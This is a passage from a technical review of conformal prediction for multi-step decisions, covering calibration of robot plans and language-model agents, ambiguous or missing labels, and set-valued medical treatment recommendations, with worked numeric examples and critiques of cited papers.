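Ren and colleagues also claim that the whole-plan sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's scores are true probabilities. The theorem they cite doesn't support this, because it requires ranking plans by the probability that the entire plan is right, and ranking them by their lowest step probability can give a different order. For example, if the steps are independent, a plan whose steps are right with probabilities 0.5, 1 and 1 is right 50% of the time, while a plan with 0.6 at each of three steps is right 22% of the time. The second plan still ranks higher because its lowest step probability is 0.6 rather than 0.5. This problem doesn't affect the coverage guarantee.

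### A three-step example

Suppose the designers of a sorting robot have nine calibration runs of three items each and accept a miscoverage risk of 0.2 per run. The table gives invented scores for the correct bin at each step.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
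| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, the threshold is the second-lowest plan score, 0.31. Only run 8 falls below it.

If the designers had pooled the 27 steps and applied the same rule, the threshold would have been 0.62. Only four steps (15%) score below that, but they belong to four different runs, so 44% of the runs would contain a miss. Calibrating each step separately at a third of the limit would be safe, but with fewer than 14 runs the robot would have to keep every action.

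Now the robot starts a new run with a crab, a carrot and a pumpkin.

1. For the crab, only the toy bin passes, with its usual 0.90, so the robot puts it there.
2. For the carrot, vegetables (0.55) and orange things (0.37) both pass, so the robot asks, and the person chooses the orange bin.
3. The next picture shows a carrot among the orange things. The pumpkin scores 0.66 for orange things, 0.30 for vegetables and 0.04 for toys, so the robot puts it in the orange bin without asking.

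If the person wanted that, the right plan's lowest score is 0.37, from the carrot, so the whole-plan set contains the plan. If the person wanted the pumpkin with the vegetables, the lowest score is 0.30, so the plan falls just outside the set and the robot makes its mistake at the third step.

### Why the robot's own mistakes do not break the bound

The threshold comes from runs in which every earlier step was right, but a deployed robot sometimes gets a step wrong. If it drops the carrot among the toys, the later pictures show a mix of items in the bins that appeared in no calibration run, and the model's scores for the next item may be meaningless.

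The bound still holds over several steps because the robot's first wrong step counts as a miss, meaning that the prediction set left out the right action. Each new scenario has an *ideal run*, in which the robot takes the right action at every step. This run arises in the same way as the calibration runs, so the guarantee applies to it. As long as each prediction set contains the right action, the robot takes that action, either on its own or after asking, and the actual run matches the ideal one.

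When the robot first goes wrong, it is still looking at the same situation as in the ideal run. It can go wrong there only if the right action is missing from its set. The ideal plan then has a step that scores below $\lambda$, so its lowest score is below $\lambda$ too, and calibration has counted the plan as a miss. Therefore

$$P(\text{the actual run contains a wrong action}) \le P(\text{the ideal plan is not covered}) \le \alpha.$$

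The scores after the first mistake never enter the calculation, so it doesn't matter how unreliable they are.

For the same reason, the bound doesn't limit the damage after that mistake. A run in which the robot misplaces only one carrot counts the same as a run in which misplacing the carrot causes it to misplace everything afterward.

As in single-step tasks, the person must answer correctly and the robot must carry out its actions as planned for the bound to hold. If the gripper drops the carrot into the wrong bin, the run departs from the ideal run even though every prediction set so far contained the right action, and calibration doesn't account for that departure. Changes in the surroundings that the robot didn't cause are a separate problem.

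### Limits on other risks grow

A user may also want to limit something else over a whole run, such as the chance that the robot asks at least one question. The robot's own mistakes do affect whether this kind of limit holds. After misplacing the carrot, the robot may see bins whose contents make no sense, spread its confidence evenly and ask about every remaining item. No calibration run shows this behaviour, so a limit on questions that holds for ideal runs can fail for actual ones.

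Lidard and colleagues account for this by adding the two limits. Let $\alpha_1$ be the limit on miscoverage and $\alpha_k$ the limit on some other event $E_k$, with both calibrated on ideal runs. If $E_k$ happens in an actual run, then either it also happens in the ideal run or the actual run has departed from the ideal one. Departures happen in at most a share $\alpha_1$ of runs, hence

$$P(E_k \text{ in the actual run}) \le P(E_k \text{ in the ideal run}) + P(\text{departure}) \le \alpha_k + \alpha_1.$$

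The miscoverage limit stays at $\alpha_1$, because a departure already counts as a miss. For any other event, a departure creates an extra opportunity to occur that was not covered in calibration.

To hold the overall risk of $E_k$ to a chosen level, the designers subtract the miscoverage limit $\alpha_1$ from that level before calibrating. For example, if at most 40% of runs should include a question and the miscoverage limit is 15%, they calibrate the limit on questions at 25%.

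Lidard and colleagues add that designers should calibrate at zero if the subtraction gives a negative number, but the resulting bound still exceeds the desired overall limit. If that limit is 10% and the miscoverage limit is 15%, the bound is $0 + 15\% = 15\%$. Their tests also cannot certify a risk of exactly zero with any finite number of examples. A user who wants an overall limit of 10% on some other risk has to set the miscoverage limit below 10% first.

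### KnowNo's sorting trial

Ren and colleagues tested sequence-level calibration on a real robot arm that sorted toy food for a simulated person who prefers healthy food. The arm had to put food the person likes on a blue plate and food the person dislikes on a green one. Each run used three items from a collection of 28. The instructions to the language model, PaLM-2L, gave only some of the person's preferences. For example, they listed corn and pear as likes and pretzels and peaches as dislikes, but left out avocado and pizza.

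The robot could sort the items in any order, so several actions could be right at the same step. To define one correct plan per run, Ren and colleagues always choose the acceptable action with the highest score, in both calibration and deployment. When the robot asks for help, it lists the options in order of score, and the person has to pick the highest acceptable one. If the person picks a different acceptable option, the run departs from the kind of plan that the calibration covers, even though the choice isn't a mistake.

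The target success rate for whole plans was 75%. Simple Set did not guarantee this rate, so Ren and colleagues first adjusted it in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of planning errors. They then ran both methods on the arm for 50 trials each.

| Method | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Average set size | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
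| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help at noticeably fewer steps, but the difference in whole runs was only four out of 50. KnowNo's 76% success rate is consistent with the guarantee but is only a weak test of it, because the standard error with 50 trials is about six percentage points. When Ren and colleagues gave Simple Set the 75% target directly, it asked for help at 87% of steps.

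The trial also shows that a guarantee for whole plans can require many questions. If errors at different steps were independent, the model's top choice would have been right at about 74% of steps, because $0.74^3$ is roughly 0.41. The robot still asked at 58% of steps and finished only four runs without asking a question.

### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent that searches the web or edits files may take dozens of steps, and each step depends on what the agent has already read and written. After reviewing the literature, Lin and colleagues conclude that standard conformal methods don't directly apply to such runs. Successive steps are not exchangeable, earlier decisions change which states come later, and whether a step was correct may depend on how the task ends.

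Sequence-level calibration deals with the first two problems if complete runs are exchangeable and someone reliable answers the agent's questions. It doesn't solve the third, because it requires a right action for every step. An agent that runs a useless search and then a better one can still finish its task, but under the lowest-score rule the useless search makes the whole plan a miss.

Lin and colleagues discuss a different label, which counts a step as correct if success is still possible afterwards. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, and recoverable errors no longer count as incorrect steps. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because it depends on everything the agent could still do.

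The length of these runs is also a problem. If an agent has a 3% chance of failing at each step after succeeding at all the earlier ones, it completes a 50-step run only 22% of the time. To keep miscoverage at 15% over 50 independent and equally difficult steps, sequence-level calibration would need a threshold so low that the right action falls below it at only about 0.3% of steps. Unless the model is very good at telling right actions from wrong ones, the sets would be large and the agent would ask for help almost constantly.

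Real steps are not independent, and this helps somewhat. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the survey gives

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

A positive correlation between steps raises the chance that the whole plan succeeds, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text. For both models they tested, success at a step was positively correlated with success at all the earlier steps. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the separate success rates underestimated how often a run was still free of errors. In chains of linked questions, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was slight. Where failures do cluster, calibrating a threshold on whole runs automatically benefits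 from the clustering, whereas dividing the limit among the steps does not.

### Adjusting the threshold during training

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) calibrate a sequence of decisions without defining a right action at each step. Their system answers questions with a cheap language model (LLaMA-2-7B or LLaMA-3.2-3B) and an expensive one (GPT-4o). In each of up to four rounds, the cheap model generates its reasoning and an answer. Given this text, the expensive model outputs "yes" or a corrected answer, which costs little because the output is only a few words. A small neural network then chooses whether to accept the cheap model's answer, accept the expensive model's or continue to another round.

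The network gives each of these three actions a probability, and the system follows every action whose probability reaches a threshold $\kappa$. Only "another round" leads to further choices, so four rounds produce at most eight answers. A question counts as covered if the resulting set contains the correct answer or if no sequence of actions could have produced that answer. Questions that neither model ever answers correctly therefore count as covered, so a 90% coverage target is not a target for accuracy.

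Training changes the network, so a threshold that suited it yesterday may not suit it today. Si and colleagues therefore move $\kappa$ a little after each training question. Their printed formula raises it after a miss, which would make the sets smaller and cause more misses. The sign looks reversed, and the update should presumably be

$$\kappa_{\text{new}} = \kappa - \eta\,(\text{miss} - \alpha),$$

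where "miss" is 1 or 0 and $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.009 and a covered question raises it by 0.001. These movements cancel out when one question in ten is a miss.

The update guarantees the right coverage only in the limit. Coverage converges to $1-\alpha$ if the questions are independent draws from one distribution, training converges, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For arbitrary sequences of questions, the long-run average error tends to zero. Neither result bounds the risk after a particular number of questions. Si and colleagues therefore freeze the final network and calibrate $\kappa$ once more in the ordinary way, on 200 questions kept out of training. This last calibration gives the finished system its guarantee, while the online updates help train a network that works well with a threshold.

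The system was tested on 200 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows results for HotpotQA with LLaMA-2-7B as the cheap model and a target of 90%. Cost is the total API fee for the test questions.

| Method | Cost in cents | Coverage | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the threshold (Si and colleagues) | 6.6 | 90.2% | 2.35 |
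| Trained without it, calibrated afterwards | 7.8 | 90.5% | 2.19 |
| Trained without it, threshold updated online | 7.5 | 89.7% | 2.38 |
| Fixed cutoffs on GPT-4o's uncertainty | 9.2 | 92.3% | 2.00 |
| Trained to give a single answer | 4.7 | 83.2% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o alone, deciding when to stop | 827 | 90.8% | 2.39 |

Training with the threshold saved 12% to 16% compared with the two closest alternatives. The tables show savings from 8% to 64% across all four combinations of dataset and cheap model, whereas Si and colleagues give a range of 12% to 27% in their text. The largest savings were on MMLU with LLaMA-2-7B, where the alternatives usually ran two or three rounds before stopping.

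The system reaches 90% coverage by giving more than two answers on average, and it has no rule for choosing among them. When it had to give only one, coverage fell to 83%. As with the robots, the coverage guarantee limits how often the final answer is wrong only if someone who can tell which answer is right makes the choice.

### Covering one successful attempt

For web tasks, a designer may care only whether the agent completes the task. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent attempt a task several times and calibrates the number of attempts. Each attempt is a complete sequence of actions, so nobody has to label individual steps.

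The tasks come from WebVoyager, a collection of everyday errands such as finding a research paper or reserving a hotel room. After each attempt, a language model estimates what percentage of the task the agent has completed. The agent stops when an estimate exceeds a threshold or when it runs out of attempts. The output is the list of its attempts, and it counts as covered if at least one succeeded. A language model also labels attempts as successful or not, so the guarantee applies to those labels.

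A higher threshold can only add attempts to the list, so coverage never falls as the threshold rises. The designers choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{calibration tasks with a successful attempt on the list}}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This is the conformal risk control rule from earlier, written in terms of successes instead of misses. With 99 calibration tasks and a target of 65%, at least 65 of the tasks need a successful attempt. If no threshold reaches the target, the system cannot give a meaningful guarantee, just as a robot with too few examples has to keep every action.

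A single attempt succeeded nearly 60% of the time. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues could guarantee success rates above 65% with an average of fewer than two attempts, and the rate rose to nearly 80% with more attempts. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would be enough to succeed 84% of the time. The slower improvement suggests that many failures come from tasks the agent can hardly do, where more attempts help little.

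Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues apply the same framework to a chatbot that must decide when to stop asking for clarification. A language model rates how ambiguous the user's question is after each clarification, and the chatbot answers once the rating passes a calibrated threshold. The question is then guaranteed to be unambiguous with at least the chosen probability. Another clarification might occasionally make a conversation more confusing. Ordinary conformal risk control does not allow for this, but Conf-Gen requires only that further questions help on average.

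A guarantee that at least one attempt succeeds is much weaker than a guarantee that every action is correct. An agent that reserves the wrong hotel on its first attempt and the right one on its second counts as a success, although the user may have to pay for two rooms. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running all the attempts in a simulated environment, showing the user the resulting plans and carrying out only the one the user chooses. This prevents the double booking if the simulation is accurate and the user recognizes the plan that works.

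## What counts as the optimal action, and who labels it

Calibration compares the model's scores with the right answers for past situations, so someone has to supply those answers. For the carrot this is easy, because the person knows which bin they had in mind. But two actions can be equally good, the right one can be missing from the list, experts can disagree about which is right, and in medicine nobody may ever learn which treatment would have worked best. Designers can still calibrate in these cases, but the guarantee then applies to whatever they recorded as the right answer.

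### Several acceptable actions

When someone asks KnowNo's kitchen robot for a cola, it can bring either a Coke or a Pepsi. Ren and colleagues label such an example with the acceptable action that the model scores highest. If $A^*$ is the set of acceptable actions, the label is

$$a^{\max} = \arg\max_{a \in A^*} \text{score}(x, a).$$

Suppose the model gives 0.50 to the Coke, 0.35 to the Pepsi and 0.10 to a bottle of water. The label is the Coke, and the example's calibration score is 0.50. The rank argument still works because the designers apply the same rule to every example, so examples that were exchangeable remain so. In a new situation, the prediction set therefore contains the highest-scoring acceptable action with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

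A threshold that admits one action also admits every action with a higher score. The set therefore contains the highest-scoring acceptable action exactly when it contains any acceptable action, so KnowNo's guarantee covers at least one acceptable action. Yuan and colleagues' stricter guarantee covers every acceptable action. For the cola request, a threshold of 0.40 would be low enough under KnowNo's definition but too high under theirs.

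At a threshold of 0.30, both drinks pass and the robot asks which one to bring, although either would do. Ren and colleagues drew their kitchen instructions evenly from seven types, two of which had several acceptable answers. For example, either a Red Bull or jalapeño chips would satisfy "Bring me something with a kick". Some of the robot's questions were therefore probably unnecessary, but the published totals don't count them separately.

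*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a set of medical treatments as achieving coverage if it contains at least one optimal treatment. A set can meet this definition while omitting other treatments that are equally good. In the paper's simulation, two treatments were equally good for nearly two thirds of patients. A conventional method that always recommended a single treatment chose an optimal one for 96% of patients but gave the complete list of optimal treatments for only 35%, so a doctor who would have preferred the cheaper of two equally good treatments would not have known there was a choice.

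Multi-step plans need more care because which actions are acceptable at each step can depend on what the robot did earlier. The acceptable plans form a tree, and labelling only the highest-scoring acceptable action at each step, as in KnowNo's food-sorting trial, reduces it to a single branch.

If the robot leaves that branch, it can make a mistake that the calibration did not count. Suppose sorting the corn first and sorting the pizza first are equally acceptable, with scores of 0.50 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.30. After the corn, the right next action scores 0.70. After the pizza, the right next action scores 0.20 and a wrong one scores 0.75. The calibrated branch starts with the corn and never falls below 0.50, so the plan counts as covered. But both first moves pass the threshold, so the robot asks a person to choose. If the person chooses the pizza, the next set contains only the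 wrong action, and the robot carries it out.

KnowNo's rule that the person must pick the highest-ranked acceptable option prevents this, but real users have no reason to treat the order of a list as an instruction. It would be safer to let them tick every acceptable option and have the robot take the highest-scoring one.

### The right action is not on the list

KnowNo's language model writes four plans. If none of them is right, the correct label is the catch-all answer, "an option not listed here". A prediction set that contains this answer counts as covering the correct label, even though the person still has to supply the action.

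The same coverage can therefore require very different amounts of work from the person. Choosing between two bowls takes a moment, but supplying a missing plan means doing the robot's planning. A language model could write four useless plans every time, give the catch-all a score near one, and achieve perfect coverage while the person did all the planning. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often the person must supply the plan, so designers should also report how often the catch-all was the right answer.

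When a set contains only the catch-all, the robot has no plan to carry out and must ask for help. A help rate that counts only sets with two or more members would leave out this request. If one of the listed plans was right, the set counts as miscoverage, but a reliable person can still name the right plan. The dangerous error occurs when no listed plan is right and the set contains only a wrong plan.

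KnowNo shuffles the four plans and the catch-all before the model chooses a letter, so the catch-all can land on any letter. GPT-3.5's bias towards D and E therefore favours whichever options are in the last two places.

The carrot robot has a fixed list of intents with no catch-all, and calibration examples drawn from that list cannot show which intents are missing. If a person sorted by size, no intent on the list would be correct. The method also leaves out compromises, such as setting the carrot aside, that are not the best action under any single intent.

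### When labellers disagree

Many datasets, including ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, use majority vote to settle disagreements between annotators. This makes the labels look more certain than they are.

Suppose 60% of people want a carrot with the vegetables and 40% want it with the orange things. The designers ask many people and record the majority answer, so every carrot in the calibration set is labeled with the vegetable bin, which has a score of 0.55. Any threshold between 0.37 and 0.55 covers all these labels and excludes the orange bin. The robot then puts every carrot with the vegetables without asking, which is wrong for 40% of people, even though its prediction sets always contain the recorded label.

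For carrots, the designers could record what each person wanted. In medicine, confirming a patient's condition may require invasive and expensive tests, so expert opinions are often the only labels available. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies how to calibrate with such labels.

They first demonstrate the problem on artificial data. They draw points from three overlapping clouds, so they know the true label of each point and the exact probability of each label at each location. They then simulate a panel so large that its majority vote always picks the most probable label, and calibrate a small neural network on these votes with a target of 95%. The network's prediction sets contain the voted label 95% of the time on average, as guaranteed, but contain the true label significantly less often. A larger panel would not help, because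 the vote already picks the most probable label every time.

#### Sampling labels from expert opinions

Stutz and colleagues keep the disagreement by turning the experts' opinions into probabilities, called *plausibilities*. If each expert names one label, a label's plausibility is the share of experts who chose it. Doctors often rank conditions instead, and a condition then gets a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Conditions tied for a place share its weight, and the totals are rescaled to sum to one. If a single doctor ranks eczema above psoriasis and excludes everything else, eczema gets a plausibility of 2/3 and psoriasis gets 1/3.

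*Monte Carlo conformal prediction* then draws $m$ labels at random for each of the $n$ calibration examples, in proportion to their plausibilities. This gives $mn$ scores, and the threshold is the score in position

$$\lfloor \alpha m(n+1) \rfloor - m + 1,$$

counting from the lowest. With $m=1$, this is ordinary split conformal prediction on randomly drawn labels. The guarantee depends on the version:

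| Version | Guaranteed coverage | With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| One label per example | $1-\alpha$ | 90% |
| Several labels per example | $1-2\alpha$ | 80% |
| Several labels, with a correction from separate examples | $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$ | 89.1% |

With one label per example, the finished system's coverage can vary considerably depending on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per example reduces this variation, but the repeated copies of each calibration example are not exchangeable with the new situation. The proof therefore averages the p-values computed from each of the $m$ draws. An average of dependent p-values is a valid p-value only after doubling, so the bound on miscoverage rises from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$. In the experiments, coverage still stayed close to $1-\alpha$.

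The corrected version uses part of the calibration set to estimate how these averages are distributed, and adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n')}$, where $n'$ is the number of examples in that part. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin alone exceeds $\alpha$ if $n'$ is below 265, and every set then contains every label.

All three guarantees apply to labels drawn from the experts' combined opinions. Stutz and colleagues state that a guarantee for the true labels is impossible if nobody ever observes them. If every doctor on the panel overlooks a condition, its plausibility is zero and the sets need not include it.

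The main test uses photographs of skin conditions from 1,949 cases, with 419 possible conditions. The target coverage was 73%, close to how often the classifier's three most likely conditions included the majority label. Calibrating on majority labels covered only 62% of the experts' combined opinions. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with ten labels per case reached 73% on average over 100 random splits, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The smaller sets looked more useful partly because they left out conditions that some doctors considered plausible, including melanoma in one example.

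#### Sets of probability distributions

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) calibrate the plausibilities themselves instead of sampling labels from them. For a new case, they construct a *credal region*, the set of all probability distributions over the labels under which the model's average score reaches a calibrated threshold. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the region includes the distribution that the experts' opinions would produce.

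The next step is to find the smallest set of labels whose probability is at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the region. This set contains the correct label with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\alpha)$, or about 90% if both error levels are 0.05. "Correct" again means correct according to the experts' combined opinions, unless the plausibilities happen to match the true probabilities.

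A region's advantage is that it can separate two reasons for uncertainty. If all its distributions are spread over several labels, the experts would probably disagree about the case, and asking another is unlikely to settle it. If the region contains both concentrated and spread-out distributions, it is unclear how ambiguous the case is, and more data could help. Caprio and colleagues measure this with entropy but acknowledge an ongoing debate about whether uncertainty can be divided this way.

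In theory, the label sets of Caprio and colleagues are never larger than an earlier kind derived from the same regions. But they note that Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which adapts ordinary conformal sets to ambiguous labels, generally gave smaller sets than that earlier kind, so the new sets are not necessarily an improvement on it. Constructing the new sets also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm checks every possible subset of labels. With 419 skin conditions there would be $2^{419}$ subsets, and Caprio and colleagues instead sorted the cases into low, medium and high risk.

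Their printed algorithm is also flawed, because it sorts the subsets by increasing probability and returns the first that reaches $1-\delta$, which need not be the smallest. If the region holds a single distribution with probabilities 0.92, 0.045, 0.02 and 0.015, and $\delta$ is 0.05, the first two labels are enough, with a total of 0.965. The algorithm instead returns the first, third and fourth, because their total of 0.955 is lower. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the claim about size is false. Sorting by size first would fix this.

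### What wrong labels cost

A simple bound covers every kind of labelling error. Let $\tilde a$ be the recorded label, and let $\eta$ be the probability that it is wrong. For a new situation, $\tilde a$ is the label that the same labellers would have given. Calibration keeps the probability that the set omits $\tilde a$ within $\alpha$. If the set omits the true optimal action $a^*$, then either the label is wrong, or the label equals $a^*$ and the set omits it. Hence

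$$P(a^* \notin C(x)) \le P(\tilde a \notin C(x)) + P(\tilde a \ne a^*) \le \alpha + \eta.$$

With a limit of 0.10 and 5% wrong labels, the true miscoverage risk is at most 15%. A user who needs a true risk of at most 10% can calibrate at 0.05 instead. If the share of wrong labels, $\eta$, is 10% or more, no positive limit is low enough to guarantee that risk. In the carrot example, the majority label is wrong for 40% of people, so if carrots are a tenth of all items and the other labels are right, $\eta$ is 4%.

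The harm from wrong labels depends on the scores the model gives them. Careless slips, such as clicking on the wrong bin, usually get low scores. Suppose 5% of labels are such slips, spread evenly over all situations, and the limit is 0.10. The slips account for half the misses that calibration allows, so the threshold is lower than it would be with clean labels, and the true risk is only about 5.3% ($0.05/0.95$). The robot is safer than the user requested, but it asks more questions.

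Errors that the labeller and the model share are worse. If both mistake a toy orange for fruit, the example is recorded in the calibration data as a success with a high score. The robot later puts toy oranges in the wrong bin without asking for help, and nothing in that data reveals the mistake. Shared errors are especially likely if the model learned from the same labellers.

Designers can estimate $\eta$ by checking a random sample of labels more carefully. If they find 10 errors in 200, the best estimate is 5%, but a true rate of about 8% is still plausible. The label error rate $\eta$ is separate from $h$, the share of people's answers that are wrong when the deployed robot asks for help. If both kinds of error occur, the bound on wrong actions becomes $\alpha + \eta + h \times \text{help rate}$.

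### When nobody observes the optimal action

Checking a sample of labels requires a way to find out the right answers. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment sees how that patient fares, but not how the patient would have fared on another. The records therefore list treatments and their outcomes without identifying which treatment was optimal for each patient.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues call a treatment $a$ optimal for patients with characteristics $x$ if it has the highest average outcome $\mu(x,a)$ among those patients, with higher values being better. This treatment is best on average for similar patients but may not be best for a particular patient. Estimating $\mu$ from past records requires that every treatment had some chance of being given to every kind of patient, and that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice was unrelated to how the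 patients would have responded. The second assumption fails if doctors acted on relevant information that they did not record.

#### The greatest-lower-bound method

The more direct of their two methods uses confidence intervals rather than conformal prediction. It computes an interval for each treatment's average outcome, finds the highest lower bound, and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least that high.

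In an invented example, the intervals are 6 to 9 for treatment A, 5 to 8 for B and 3 to 5.5 for C. The highest lower end is 6, so A and B stay in the set. C drops out because even its best value, 5.5, is below A's worst value, 6.

To see why this works, let $b$ be the treatment with the highest lower end, and let $\ell$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of the intervals. If the lower end for $b$ and the upper end for an optimal treatment $a^*$ are both on the correct side of the truth, then

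$$\ell(x,b) \le \mu(x,b) \le \mu(x,a^*) \le u(x,a^*),$$

so $a^*$ stays in the set. Each end is wrong with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the method keeps an optimal treatment with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds for each patient profile separately, which is stronger than the average guarantee of conformal prediction.

The difficulty is getting valid intervals, for which Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues say there are few established methods. Choosing the highest of several lower ends also favours those that are too high by chance, so they say it may be necessary to choose $b$ on separate data.

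#### Conformal prediction with estimated labels

Their other method estimates the missing labels and then calibrates on them. It divides the records into three parts.

1. On the first part, train any algorithm that recommends a treatment. Its recommendations will serve as labels.
2. On the second part, estimate $\mu$ and use it to score treatments. The score of $a$ is the highest estimated outcome among the other treatments minus the estimated outcome of $a$, so low scores are good.
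3. On the third part, calculate the scores of the recommended treatments and set the cutoff in the usual way.

The resulting guarantee applies to the recommendations. It carries over to the optimal treatments only if they pass the cutoff at least as often as required, which nobody can check directly. In the extreme case where the algorithm always recommends the treatment with the best estimated outcome, every calibration score is zero or negative, so the cutoff is also at most zero. Apart from ties, each set then contains at most one treatment, however poor the estimates are.

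Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues counteract this by replacing each recommendation in the calibration set, with probability $r$, with a treatment drawn uniformly at random. Random treatments tend to have worse scores, so the cutoff becomes looser and the sets grow. Coverage is guaranteed for large enough $r$ if random treatments score worse in general than both the recommended and the truly optimal treatments, and a continuity condition holds. But the sufficient value of $r$ depends on unknown quantities, so the method has no formal guarantee at any particular $r$ below 1.

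At $r=1$ the guarantee holds under these assumptions, but the sets are nearly useless. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a large calibration set, a random treatment must be in the set about 90% of the time, so the average set contains about 90% of all treatments.

#### Results with known and unknown answers

In a simulation, researchers know the optimal treatments, so they can measure coverage. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues used 10,000 training records, 5,000 test patients, four treatments and a 90% coverage target. The table includes the single-treatment method mentioned earlier, based on a causal forest, and a much weaker one based on a linear model.

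| Method | Average number of treatments | At least one optimal treatment | All optimal treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest, single treatment | 1.00 | 96% | 35% |
| Conformal, labels from the causal forest, $r=0$ | 1.49 | 97% | 82% |
| The same with $r=0.1$ | 1.63 | 98% | 93% |
| Weak linear model, single treatment | 1.00 | 35% | 35% |
| Conformal, labels from the weak linear model, $r=0$ | 3.45 | 100% | 100% |
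| Greatest lower bound, linear model with interactions | 1.62 | 97% | 92% |
| Greatest lower bound, regression forest | 2.64 | 100% | 100% |

With good labels, a little randomness made the sets much more likely to include both of two equally good treatments, but added 0.14 treatments per patient. With bad labels, the method kept coverage high by including almost every treatment. The weak model recommended a non-optimal treatment for about 65% of patients, so the bound $\alpha + \eta$ is about 75%, yet the observed miscoverage was close to zero. Like careless slips, the bad labels had poor scores, which moved the cutoff toward larger sets. The greatest-lower-bound method's results depend heavily on the intervals, since the forest's sets were 1.02 treatments larger on average.

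Coverage can't be tested in the real applications because the optimal treatments are unknown. One application uses records of 18,538 ovarian stimulation cycles from in-vitro fertilization, with six hormone dose levels as the treatments and the number of follicles as the outcome. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied the conformal method with $r$ set to 0, 0.3 and 0.6. As $r$ fell, high doses dropped out of the sets while middle doses consistently stayed in. They interpret this as a trend towards lower doses, in agreement with recent clinical evidence. Most patients' sets contained several doses, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation, a dangerous overreaction to the hormones.

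The method itself causes part of the shrinking. At $r=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, at most a sixth ($0.1/0.6$) of the random doses can fall outside the sets, so the average set must contain at least about five of the six doses. At $r=0.3$ the minimum is about four. The informative part is which doses drop out first, and this depends on the estimated outcomes being right. The follicle count also leaves out the harm high doses can do, so the doctor has to weigh that harm when choosing from the set.

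The other application is deciding whether to give accident victims a massive transfusion. The training data held 32,480 records with 31 patient and accident characteristics, and the outcome was survival. With only two options, a set either recommends one or leaves the decision to the doctor. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues compared the methods by estimating how patients would fare if doctors chose from each set in proportion to their past choices. All the methods gave similar results, close to those of the doctors.

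The top candidate was the greatest-lower-bound method with a linear model. On 6,679 further patients, it left the decision to the doctor in 15% of cases and made a single recommendation in the rest. Because the estimates were similar, there is little reason to expect these recommendations to improve survival. The estimates also depend on the records containing everything relevant that the doctors saw, which is a strong assumption in an emergency room.

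## Counting errors and weighing their cost

Miscoverage risk counts every omission of the right action as one error, so a robot that puts a carrot in the wrong bin counts the same as one that drops a bottle of pills among the toys. A user who cares how serious each mistake is has to weigh them differently. That user may also want an action that is sensible under uncertainty but would not be the best choice whatever the truth turned out to be. A set of optimal actions can never contain such an action.

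### A compromise that is never optimal

Suppose a person wants a robot to put a carrot either with the vegetables or with the orange things, and the two are equally likely. The robot can put the carrot in the vegetable bin (A), put it in the bin for orange things (B), or leave it on the table for the person to put away (C). The costs in this example are invented.

| Action | Cost if the person wants vegetables | Cost if the person wants orange | Average cost |
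|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C has the lowest average cost, but it is not the optimal action $a^*$ for either person. Lidard and colleagues' robot builds its prediction set from the best action for each intent, so even at a threshold of zero the set is only {A, B}. The miscoverage risk is then zero even though the set omits C. Adding C to the list of candidates by hand would not help much, because C is never recorded as the right action, so calibration gives no reason to keep it.

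If the robot can ask a reliable person, the omission matters only when a question costs more than 3. It matters more when the robot acts alone. With probabilities of 0.66 for vegetables and 0.34 for orange, a threshold of 0.38 leaves only A in the set, so the robot uses the vegetable bin without asking. This has an average cost of 3.4, while leaving the carrot on the table (C) would cost 3. C is the best of the three actions whenever both intents have a probability above 0.3.

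### Sets of outcomes

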